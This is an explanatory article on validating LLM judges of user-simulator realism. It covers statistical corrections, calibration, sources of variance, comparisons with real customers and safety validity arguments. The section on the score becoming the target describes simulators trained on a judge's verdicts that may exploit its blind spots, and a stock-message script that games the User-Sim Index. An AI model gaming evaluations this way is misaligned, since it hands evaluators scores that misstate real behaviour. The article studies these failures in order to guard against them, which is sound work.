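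A score also can't be corrected when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect in agents' conversations with customers. On one set of conversations it flagged no defects, and no formula can estimate the true rate from that zero. On sets where it did flag some, a reported rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%. Even this range is only illustrative, because the sensitivity was the share of defect types caught, while the reported rate was a share of turns. Likewise, the shop can't use a sensitivity measured on single messages to correct a score for whole conversations.

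### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the two error rates and subtracts the judge's average error:

- estimate = judge's average on the new transcripts − average of (judge's score − panel's score) on the calibration set

Suppose the judge passes 140 of 200 calibration transcripts and the panel passes 120. The judge's average error is 0.10, so a 70% pass rate on new transcripts becomes 60% after correction. The same formula works for scores from 1 to 5. The Rogan-Gladen method can also handle this scale, but it requires estimates of how often the judge gives each score for each panel score, and a 200-transcript calibration set may contain very few examples of some combinations.

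The two methods can give the same estimate with very different uncertainty. Let n be the number of new transcripts and m the number in the calibration set, of which the panel passes m₁ and fails m₀. The approximate variances are:

- Rogan-Gladen: [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²
- PPI: p(1 − p)/n + [θ(1 − Se) + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − (p − θ)²]/m

Dividing by J² is what makes the first method so sensitive to a weak judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI always has the smaller variance unless the judge is perfect. They also recommend a tuned version, PPI++, which starts from the panel's average on the calibration set and gives the judge's scores less weight the less they track the panel's:

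- estimate = panel's average + λ × (judge's average on new transcripts − judge's average on the calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The program sets λ to the value that minimizes the variance.

The table shows the results of these formulas for 1,000 new transcripts and 200 calibration transcripts, with a true rate of 60%. The margins are in percentage points and are for 95% intervals.

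| Method | Se 0.90, Sp 0.60 | Se 0.95, Sp 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's 200 labels, no judge | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±12.1 | ±4.8 |
| PPI | ±7.0 | ±4.3 |
| PPI++ | ±5.9 | ±3.9 |

With the weaker judge, the shop would get a better estimate by averaging its 200 human labels alone than by using the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. They tested seven on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and the corrected score never had a lower variance than the human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to lower the variance. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both for the correction to improve on the human labels alone, even in the most favorable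 case, with a true rate of 50% and unlimited judge verdicts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes for calibration. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. With PPI++, they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The calibration sets held only 41 to 49 votes each, yet by a rough calculation, averaging those votes alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ protected the estimate from two weak judges, but the judges don't seem to have made it any more precise.

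### When the calibration set doesn't match

The Rogan-Gladen correction has no advantage over PPI in variance, but it is useful when the share of human-like transcripts differs between the calibration set and the transcripts being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased in this case, apart from small-sample error, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, and that error depends on the share of human-like transcripts.

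This matters for the shop because its panel's sample deliberately includes extra machine-like transcripts. Suppose half of the calibration set is human-like, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The judge passes 65% of the set, so it overstates the human-like rate by 15 percentage points on average. A new simulator whose true rate is 90% gets a raw score of 85%. PPI subtracts the 15 points, which lowers the score to 70%, while Rogan-Gladen correctly raises it to 90%.

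So PPI++ is the better choice when the shop can have people label a random sample of the transcripts it wants to score, or can reweight a sample it drew unevenly. Rogan-Gladen suits an older calibration set that the shop has to reuse, provided the judge is strong and its error rates haven't changed.

Those error rates often don't hold from one model to another. GPT-4o mini's estimated specificity in the Chatbot Arena data ranged from 0.44 to 0.74, depending on which two models it was comparing, although with so few labels some of that is noise. The human-likeness judge in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* scored the unsteered simulator 0.60 points lower than people did, a mildly steered version 0.73 lower and the most strongly steered version 0.38 lower. If a team measured the error on the unsteered simulator and used it to correct the score of the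 most strongly steered version, the corrected score would be 3.99, compared with a human average of 3.77.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared calibration set can distort a comparison. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. The judge saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. Because the questions have an answer key, the true difference is known. In biology, Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

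| Method | Gemma 3's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores rank the wrong model first, and the shared correction (second row) makes the error more than twice as large, with an interval that misses the true value by a wide margin. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction assumes these rates are equal, so it counts the judge's extra rejections of Gemma's correct answers as wrong answers. Only PPI++ ranks the right model first, though its interval narrowly misses the true value.

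Fiedler gives a formula for the bias that results from correcting model A's score with model B's error rates:

- bias = [θ_A × (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B

For the shop's two simulators, correcting B with A's rates biases the result by (2/3 × 0.2)/0.5, or about 27 points, the difference between 60% and 33%. Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction if it has to share one calibration set between models and still be unbiased, so using PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem.

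The remedy is to label some transcripts from every simulator and compare J across simulators. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, which was clear evidence against using one correction for both. But this check can miss smaller problems. In math, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0) when the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points. Raw scores can also be right by chance. In law, Mistral Large overrated both models by nearly the same amount, so the raw difference was 2.5 points and the true difference was 2.6.

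### Where the variation comes from

Intervals like these mostly cover the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of transcripts and labels. The shop's score could also have differed for other reasons.

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Use other personas and tasks |
| Simulator run | Simulate the same persona and task again |
| Judge rerun | Have the judge score the same transcript again |
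| Prompt wording | Paraphrase the judge's instructions |
| Judge model | Give the same transcripts and instructions to another model |

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, is a way to measure these sources together. An evaluator varies several of them in one study, estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each, and calculates how much more reliable the average score would be with more of each. For example, if examiners differ a lot in strictness but exam questions hardly differ in difficulty, adding a second examiner helps more than adding ten questions.

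Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, did this for two benchmarks. One of them, MindEval, has a simulated patient talk to a chatbot for ten turns, and judges rate the chatbot's care from 1 to 5. For n scenarios, m runs of each, and K judges drawn from a panel of P, the variance of the average score is:

- V(scenario)/n + V(run)/(nm) + V(residual)/(nmK) + V(judge)/K × (P − K)/(P − 1)

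The last term contains neither n nor m, so adding scenarios or runs doesn't reduce it. When GPT-5.2 was the chatbot, its average score ranged from 3.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge to 4.51 with Llama 3.3. With 50 scenarios, one run and one judge, the choice of judge accounts for about 96% of the variance. Doubling the scenarios to 100 would reduce the standard error only from 0.371 to 0.367.

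The choice of judge affected MindEval's ranking much less, and four of the five judges put the chatbots in the same order. But the judges weren't equally strict with every chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own output 0.41 points above the panel's average and GPT-5.2's output 0.54 points below it, so no single adjustment to its scores would correct both.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues recommend rotating the judges so that each one scores an equal share of the transcripts. This takes no more judge calls than using a single judge. On MT-Bench, with five judge calls per question, one judge chosen at random disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time, and rotation cut this to 20%. However, rotation only recovers the panel's average, so any bias the judges share remains.

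In other studies, the sources of variance contribute in different proportions. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in simulated conversations, differences between repeated conversations of the same scenario were the largest source, accounting for 40% to 80% of the variance in judge scores. The analysis covers only scenarios, repeated conversations and judge reruns, so those percentages don't reflect differences between judge models. An evaluation has to vary a source to measure how much it contributes.

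### Rerunning a judge doesn't remove its bias

Teams most often measure how much scores vary when the same judge is rerun, because this is the easiest source of variation to test, but it is usually among the smallest. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran one judge ten times and also compared three judge models. Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between models as between runs. In the role-vector study, the judge's scores varied by at most 0.023 points between reruns, but its average for the unsteered simulator was 0.60 below the human average, a gap that averaging more reruns would not remove.

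Rerunning the same prompt also can't measure how much its wording affects the scores. Zhu proposes having the judge score each answer under several paraphrases of the instructions. In a simulation of a judge whose score for an answer changed only with the wording, this design detected the effect of wording, and reliability averaged 0.865. However, three wordings are too few to rely on, because reliability ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 across the middle 90% of individual studies.

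Even when the wording is varied, a reliability figure can depend on the material being scored as well as on the judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* varies the wording and treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects that such a ratio also falls when the material being scored is too similar. If all of the shop's transcripts come from one good simulator, a capable judge's reliability may fall below 0.7.

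Zhu recommends calculating every coefficient a second time on error-free labels. Like the coefficient described earlier, two more borrowed statistics fail this check, because they are higher for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts than for perfect ones. With a pass mark of five out of ten, Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were right 92.8% of the time. A "dependability index" was 0.600 for Haiku and 0.543 for perfect verdicts, and a standard estimate of classification accuracy was 0.812 and 0.781. Both statistics treat the checklist as a sample from a longer one, so they count chance differences in which items it includes as error. Haiku's actual error rates were much more useful. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a team could rewrite those items.

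### What no correction repairs

A corrected score estimates what the human labels measure, so it is only as relevant as those labels. The panel that treated typos and slang as signs of a human labeled half of the simulated transcripts "human", while a perfect detector would label none of them human. With that panel's labels as its reference, PPI would raise the detector's score from 0% to 50%. That is right if the shop wants to know how human its simulator seems, but badly wrong if it wants to know whether the simulator can be told apart from real customers. More labels from the same panel would only narrow the interval around 50%.

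The corrected score also doesn't measure variety, so a simulator that repeats one excellent transcript could still score 100%.

These methods also correct only averages, not individual verdicts. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly canceled, so its overall rate was only 4 points too low. The shop could use such a judge to estimate a pass rate, but if it used the verdicts to select human-like transcripts, none of the 24 errors would cancel.

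The labels can also be biased towards the judge. In the same study, the form people filled in showed them the judge's verdict, which probably pulled their answers towards it and made the judge look more accurate than it was. The shop should hide the judge's verdicts from its panel.

### What to report

Fiedler and Zhu each give a checklist for reporting judge scores. For a judge of human-likeness, the minimum is:

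- the construct, along with the details of the panel and its agreement listed earlier
- the raw score and the corrected score, with the method of correction
- the size of the calibration set, how the shop chose it, which simulators it covers, and how many transcripts the panel passed and failed
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each simulator, with intervals, and the difference in J for any two simulators the shop compares
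- a 95% interval that allows for the limited size of both the calibration set and the new set, calculated by resampling both by task
- the judge's exact version and prompt, and how many simulator runs, judge reruns, wordings and judge models went into the score, including any that the shop never varied
- for any reliability coefficient, its value on the panel's labels and how widely the panel's scores were spread

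## Comparing judge scores with what real people do

A corrected score still estimates only what the panel would have said. If the shop wants to know how real customers will fare with its new chatbot, it needs to measure behavioral fidelity. The judge is valid for that purpose only if the simulators it scores higher also predict more accurately what real people do.

### A test across simulators

To run this test, the shop needs several simulators and a group of people, who all bring the same tasks to the same chatbot. For each simulator, the shop records the judge's average score and how far the simulated results are from the real ones. One way to measure that distance is to sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and average the gaps in the chatbot's success rate:

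- outcome error = Σ w_b |s_b − h_b|

Here w_b is the share of tasks in group b, s_b is the success rate with simulated customers, and h_b is the success rate with people. Grouping the tasks prevents errors from cancelling out when a simulator makes easy tasks too easy and hard tasks too hard. The judge passes if higher scores go with smaller outcome errors.

Each simulator is one data point, so thousands of transcripts from only five simulators won't help much. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for a rank correlation of 0.60 between the judge's scores and the simulators' accuracy.

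| Simulators | Interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 31 | 0.31 to 0.79 |

With five simulators, only a perfect match between the two rankings would be statistically significant. Twenty simulators is a reasonable minimum, and they should differ from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators and found that many behaved much alike, especially those from the same model family. Twenty versions of one model would therefore provide much less evidence than twenty distinct simulators.

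No study appears to have run this test on an LLM judge's human-likeness scores. But two studies have done the hard part, which is collecting data on how well people do with the same agent on the same tasks.

### Agents with real and simulated customers

Both studies used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests such as returns and flight changes. A program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Normally a language model plays the customer.

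*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this gap of almost 9 points may be noise, since each rate varied by about 3 points between runs. Still, a gap that large could change which of two agents a team releases.

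They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in nine groups defined by country, age and (in the United States) dialect. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person brought the agent four tasks from a set of 18. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it completed in all five. The simulated success rate on this set is therefore 50% by design, and the human results should be compared with that figure rather than the 67% to 76% for all retail tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

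The overall gap was only 5 points, but the outcome error was 15.1 points. On tasks that the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. The first gap is partly a selection effect. If the agent can complete a task 20% of the time, it has a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row, so some of the tasks that it always failed in simulation were hard rather than impossible. Selection doesn't explain the second gap.

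The error also depended on who the people were.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Outcome error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Among Americans aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant. A judge that gives each simulator one human-likeness score can't show that the simulator represents some customers better than others.

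Even when an agent succeeds equally often with simulated and real customers, it may fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually the cause, either by misunderstanding something or by doing only part of what the task required. A team that relied on the simulator would overestimate how often the agent alone was at fault and spend its time fixing the wrong problems.

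*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used more tasks but a less varied group of people. Its 451 participants, all living in the United States, together worked through all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, and worse with the four models fine-tuned to imitate people. The researchers attributed the lower rates to those four models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism, so a low agent success rate isn't evidence that a simulator is lifelike.

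The human figures in these studies are an imperfect standard. All the participants were playing customers, and someone who has really lost a parcel may be less patient. *Sim2Real* also kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 accepted as good role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tends to reject odd or careless customers, the human data will lack some of the same behavior that simulators lack.

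Participants' judgments of success often differed from the database check. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. A simulator could therefore predict the check's result well but predict customer satisfaction poorly.

### Does similar behavior mean similar outcomes?

The *Sim2Real* study scored its simulators with the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behavior: communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two measure outcome error and how closely the simulator's survey ratings of the agent match people's. The study measures behavior with word lists and text patterns rather than an LLM judge, so the index can't show whether a judge passes the test. It can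 still show how well behavioral similarity predicts outcomes.

Simulators' average behavioral similarity seems to be only weakly related to their accuracy on outcomes. A rough calculation from the main results for 16 simulators gives a rank correlation of 0.49 between the two, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.79. Most of that correlation comes from the fine-tuned models, several of which did badly on both measures. Among the other 12 simulators, it is only 0.16. GPT-5.1 ranked second of the 16 on behavior but third from last on outcomes, while GPT-4o ranked ninth on behavior and first on outcomes.

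Noise may hide a stronger relationship. Comparing one group of participants with the others gave an outcome error of 0.081 (8.1 points). GPT-4o's error was 0.096, and most simulators fell between 0.096 and 0.13. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.02 or 0.03, so there is little real difference between the simulators for any score to predict. A proper test of a judge would need either more conversations per task or simulators that differ more in quality.

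The same study does compare an LLM's human-likeness ratings with people's, but the ratings are of the agent. After each conversation, participants said whether the agent felt human-like (no, partially or yes). GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations an average of 1.11 points higher on this three-step scale than the participants did, a gap of 55% of the scale's range.

### An unhelpful assistant

The shop wants to predict how customers will react to a chatbot they haven't used yet. A simulator that closely matches how customers behave with the current chatbot can still fail at this, because it may not have learned why they behave that way.

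For *ConvApparel*, researchers at Google collected more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling the participants, they randomly assigned each request to either a helpful assistant or one built to misread keywords, go off on tangents and return poor search results. Afterwards, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

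The researchers then tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models, each in 300 conversations with either assistant. One had only a prompt describing how to behave. Another also saw similar human conversations as examples, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. There were three checks:

- whether totals such as message length and the share of rejected recommendations matched those of people
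- whether a classifier trained on human and simulated conversations took the simulated ones for human
- how the simulators reacted to the bad assistant when their examples or training data came only from the good one

In the last check, called counterfactual validation, the prompted simulator stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two simulators became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had, although neither had seen that assistant before.

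The classifier, however, identified nearly all the simulated conversations as synthetic, including those from the simulators that adapted well. The telltale signs included flawless grammar and overly regular turn-taking. If the researchers had used only the classifier, they would have had little reason to prefer any of the three simulators.

A judge that scores style can miss the opposite failure. In this example, which uses invented figures, real customers and two simulators try the shop's current chatbot and a deliberately bad one.

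| | Give up with the current chatbot | Give up with the bad chatbot | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 10% | 40% | +30 |
| Simulator A | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| Simulator B | 18% | 45% | +27 |

Simulator A matches real customers exactly in the first column, and its messages may read well in both conditions. Some real people would thank the chatbot after a fifth useless answer, so a judge has no strong reason to mark down any one transcript. But nearly all of A's simulated customers do this, an error that shows only when the two chatbots are compared. Simulator B is less accurate today but would better predict what happens when the shop changes something.

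The participants in *ConvApparel* were paid raters who knew that the assistant was an experimental prototype and might work badly, so they may have put up with more than real shoppers would. A simulator can also react by about the right amount for the wrong reason. *The Illusion of Intervention* points out that language models learn from observational data, in which certain kinds of people tend to appear in certain circumstances. Changing the circumstances in a simulation can therefore change the kind of person the model simulates. With a rude chatbot, for example, the simulator might start writing as a customer who often gets into arguments. Random assignment rules this out for the human participants, but it can happen with simulated ones unless the prompt fixes who they are.

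### Comparing sets of transcripts

If the shop has chat logs but no experiment, it can still compare the whole set of simulated transcripts with the whole set of real ones. The method that Mehri and colleagues used has three steps:

1. A language model describes the user's behavior in each conversation, covering the requests, the responses to the assistant, the background information the user gives, the style, and the function of each message (in two coding schemes).
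2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, and a program sorts these into 500 clusters of similar behavior.
3. The program compares the share of real conversations in each cluster, P(c), with the share of simulated ones, Q(c).

There are several ways to compare the shares:

- total variation = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|
- forward divergence = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c)), which is high when the simulator misses things that real users do
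- backward divergence = Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/P(c)), which is high when the simulator does things that real users rarely do

The simulator that returned one patient customer 1,000 times shows how these measures work. Real customers were 60% patient, 25% angry and 15% vague. The total variation is ½ (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.40, meaning that 40% of the simulated customers would have to be replaced with angry or vague ones to match the real mix. The forward divergence is infinite because the simulator never produces angry or vague customers. In practice, programs add a small constant to avoid this. The backward divergence is only log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, because patient customers are common among the real ones.

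Mehri and colleagues used 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator pursue the same goals. On a measure that combines the two divergences, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding. The best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and the worst by 0.608. Like real coders, Gemini's simulated coders rejected proposed solutions and asked for alternatives, but too few of them were terse and businesslike, and too many offered greetings, farewells and thanks.

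A mixture of simulators can do better than any of its members. When the researchers chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the difference fell to 0.226, from 0.246 and 0.248 for the two alone. Average judge scores cannot show this gain, because a mixture's average always lies between its members' averages.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas with those of seven simulators on eight dimensions, including intent, feedback, emotion and errors. Simulated users generally gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real users did. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told simply to be a human user and 2,102 when given a detailed persona. Yet with the simple prompt, GPT-5.2's rate of language errors was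 9.91, close to the human rate of 9.17. A simulator can match people on one dimension and differ greatly on another, which is a good reason not to combine the dimensions into one score.

These measures also have limits, since their results depend heavily on how the program represents behavior. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the conversations themselves instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users. They argue that this similarity was superficial, since the conversations were about the same topics. They are probably right, but the measure can't show whether they are. In their check with people, fifteen annotators picked the odd one out of three descriptions 86.7% of the time, which shows that the clusters make sense. But the annotators saw only the descriptions, so the check doesn't show that the language model had described the conversations accurately.

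The simulated users also talked to a newer assistant than the real users did, so some of the gap could come from the assistant. This should affect the size of the gap more than the ranking of simulators.

A simulation can also match the overall mix of behavior but be wrong about which people behave in which way. Suppose 25% of customers are angry in both the simulation and real life, but the angry simulated customers are the ones whose parcels are a day late, not three weeks late. The totals match, but the simulation isn't useful because it has the wrong customers getting angry. To catch this, the shop would have to compare the shares separately for short and long delays. Liu and colleagues similarly check whether behavior varies between subject areas in the same way for simulated and real users.

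Finally, different measures can disagree about the same simulator. HumanLM-opinion, a small model fine-tuned to imitate people, ranked second of 24 on coding by the cluster measure. On the USI it scored 46.9, the lowest of the 16 simulators in the main results. Both results may be right, because the cluster measure was applied to open-ended chat, while the USI setting requires the customer to follow detailed instructions about an order. If so, fidelity in one setting is little evidence of fidelity in the other.

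Fine-tuning can also bring a model's replies closer to real ones in style while moving them further away in meaning, and a judge that responds to length and style would score this as an improvement. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had three small models predict how particular people would reply to a post or news article, then compared the predictions with the actual replies. Fine-tuning on English data brought both the wording and the meaning closer to the real replies. In Luxembourgish, which the models knew little of, it brought the length much closer. One model went from writing almost three times as much as the real users to within 8% of their length. But for all three models, the meaning moved further from the real replies.

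### When the score becomes the target

A judge that is roughly accurate on existing simulators can become inaccurate once developers use it to build new ones, because training favors whatever raises the score, including behavior that the judge mistakenly rates as human-like.

Wang and colleagues took precautions against this in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (June 2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write replies that one judge, Qwen3.5-397B, would take for a particular person's own. They then evaluated the model with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with 360 people. Claude's scores also rose with the training, and were higher for this simulator than for those trained in other ways, on both chatbot conversations and Reddit threads. On conversations about everyday tasks, which were not used in the training, Claude's average score rose from 3.27 before this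 training to 3.86 after it, on a 1-to-7 scale where higher means more human-like.

The human results were more mixed. Each figure below is the share of 600 choices in which people picked the simulated reply over the real one.

| Simulator | Chatbot conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49% | 41% |
| Trained to match the content of the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Trained on the judge's verdicts | 57% | 50% |

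On chatbot conversations, people agreed with the judge about which simulator was best. On Reddit, people saw no significant difference between the last two simulators, though the judge preferred the one trained on verdicts. The researchers warn that a simulator may learn to exploit a judge's blind spots, and that a second judge may share them.

The simulator also shows signs of overshooting. A score of 4 means the judge can't distinguish the replies. On chatbot conversations, a version of the simulator that was given the person's earlier messages averaged 4.26, even though the reward stopped rising at 5. The researchers also didn't check whether the simulated users would do what the real ones did. For the task conversations, they measured human-likeness and similarity but not whether users reached their goals.

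Steering shows more clearly what can happen to behavior. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong and colleagues steered a model towards the user's role. This raised the user-likeness of its single requests from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5, as scored by the judge they had checked against human ratings. They then had the model play a confused student in math-tutoring conversations and counted how often its messages showed four signs of struggling.

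| Share of messages | Real students | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

With strong steering, the simulator exceeded the real students by 17.9 percentage points on average. The unsteered simulator was already about 7 points too high, and that average hid some of its error because its shortage of misunderstandings canceled part of its excess of questions. If every gap counts as an error regardless of direction, steering raised the average error only from about 16 points to 19. It made misunderstandings much more realistic but doubt and mistakes much less so. A score for how user-like the messages sound would have shown only an improvement.

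Steering also made the simulator more willing to give up, as people do, without making it better at predicting when they would. Jeong and colleagues showed it real eight-turn conversations and asked after each turn whether the user would now leave. With strong steering, it predicted an early exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%. But it named the right turn in only 4.4% of them, the same as without steering, and in about 15% it predicted that the user would leave after the first turn.

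A prompt can have this effect as well. *Sim2Real* instructed GPT-5 mini to behave more like the human customers, for instance by revealing information gradually and showing frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty doubled to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The simulator sounded more human in some respects but predicted the agent's success less accurately, with the outcome error rising from 0.18 to 0.29.

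A developer can also game a metric that involves no language model, such as the behavioral part of the USI. For each feature, the index compares the simulator's average, M, with people's average, H:

- similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The features include the share of messages that contain a word such as "please" and the share that have three words or fewer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. A script that picks from a list of stock messages and adds "please" to 15% of them would score 99 without using any information about what the customer wants.

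With enough rules like this, a script could score higher than real people do, because it can be written to match people's average behavior. When the researchers scored one group of participants against the others, the four behavioral dimensions averaged 91.7 rather than a perfect score, since any two groups of people differ a little by chance.

The outcome error is meant to catch such cases, but it has too little weight. If the script scored 95 on all four behavioral dimensions but was so incoherent that the agent never completed a task, its outcome error would be 0.636, which is the agent's success rate with people. In the version of the index without survey ratings, the script would still score (4 × 95 + 36.4)/5 ≈ 83, compared with about 76 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the highest full score of any simulator. The researchers recommend reporting behavior, outcomes and ratings separately,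 and evaluating a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it.

The measure hardest to game is a prediction about something that hasn't happened yet. Before replacing its chatbot, the shop could write down how much each simulator predicts the success rate will change, then give the new chatbot to a random 400 customers and compare them with 400 who still have the old one. That would measure the real change to within about 6 percentage points. One trial can't validate a judge, because a prediction may be right by luck, but the shop can run another each time it changes the chatbot.

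## Deciding whether the scores support a safety conclusion

A trial with 400 customers can measure a change in the success rate, but it would probably miss a rare, serious failure. If the new chatbot revealed another customer's address once in 10,000 conversations, the trial would have only about a 4% chance of including such a case. Developers therefore base many of their safety conclusions on simulated conversations, and they need an argument that the scores support those conclusions.

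### The steps from a score to safety

Michael Kane, an expert on educational testing, proposed a method for examining such arguments called argument-based validity. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down every inference between the score and the final decision, then looks for evidence on each one, focusing on the most doubtful. There are four such inferences for a human-likeness score.

| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence |
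|---|---|---|
| From the judge's score to perceived realism | People would rate the simulated users as the judge does | Agreement with a panel on the same transcripts |
| From perceived realism to behavioral fidelity | Simulated users who seem real also act as real users do | Comparisons with real people, across many simulators |
| From behavioral fidelity to the system's conduct with real people | The system treats real users as it treated the simulated ones, and the evaluator scored its conduct correctly | Forecasts checked against real use, signs that the system can't recognize a test, and experts' ratings of its conduct |
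| From conduct to safety | The test covers the users and harms that matter, and any remaining failures are rare enough | Data on who uses the system, and a limit on failures set in advance |

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for a gap in another. If a judge matches its panel perfectly but the simulated users never hide anything, the test can't show how a chatbot treats people who do. The second inference is usually the weakest because tests across simulators are lacking. An evaluator who has direct evidence of behavioral fidelity can skip the first two inferences.

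### VERA-MH: good agreement, doubtful patients

The suicide-risk test VERA-MH has much better evidence for some of these inferences than for others. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* used 90 conversations, in which three models each played ten patients with each of three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's conduct, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Four LLM judges applied the same rubric. The clinicians also rated the simulated patients.

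| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the clinicians agree on the chatbot's conduct? | Alpha 0.77 |
| Did the judge agree with the clinicians' majority view of its conduct? | Alpha 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.77 to 0.82 across the four judges |
| Did the patient seem like someone with mental health concerns? | 3.43 out of 5 |
| Did the patient communicate realistically? | 2.89 out of 5 |
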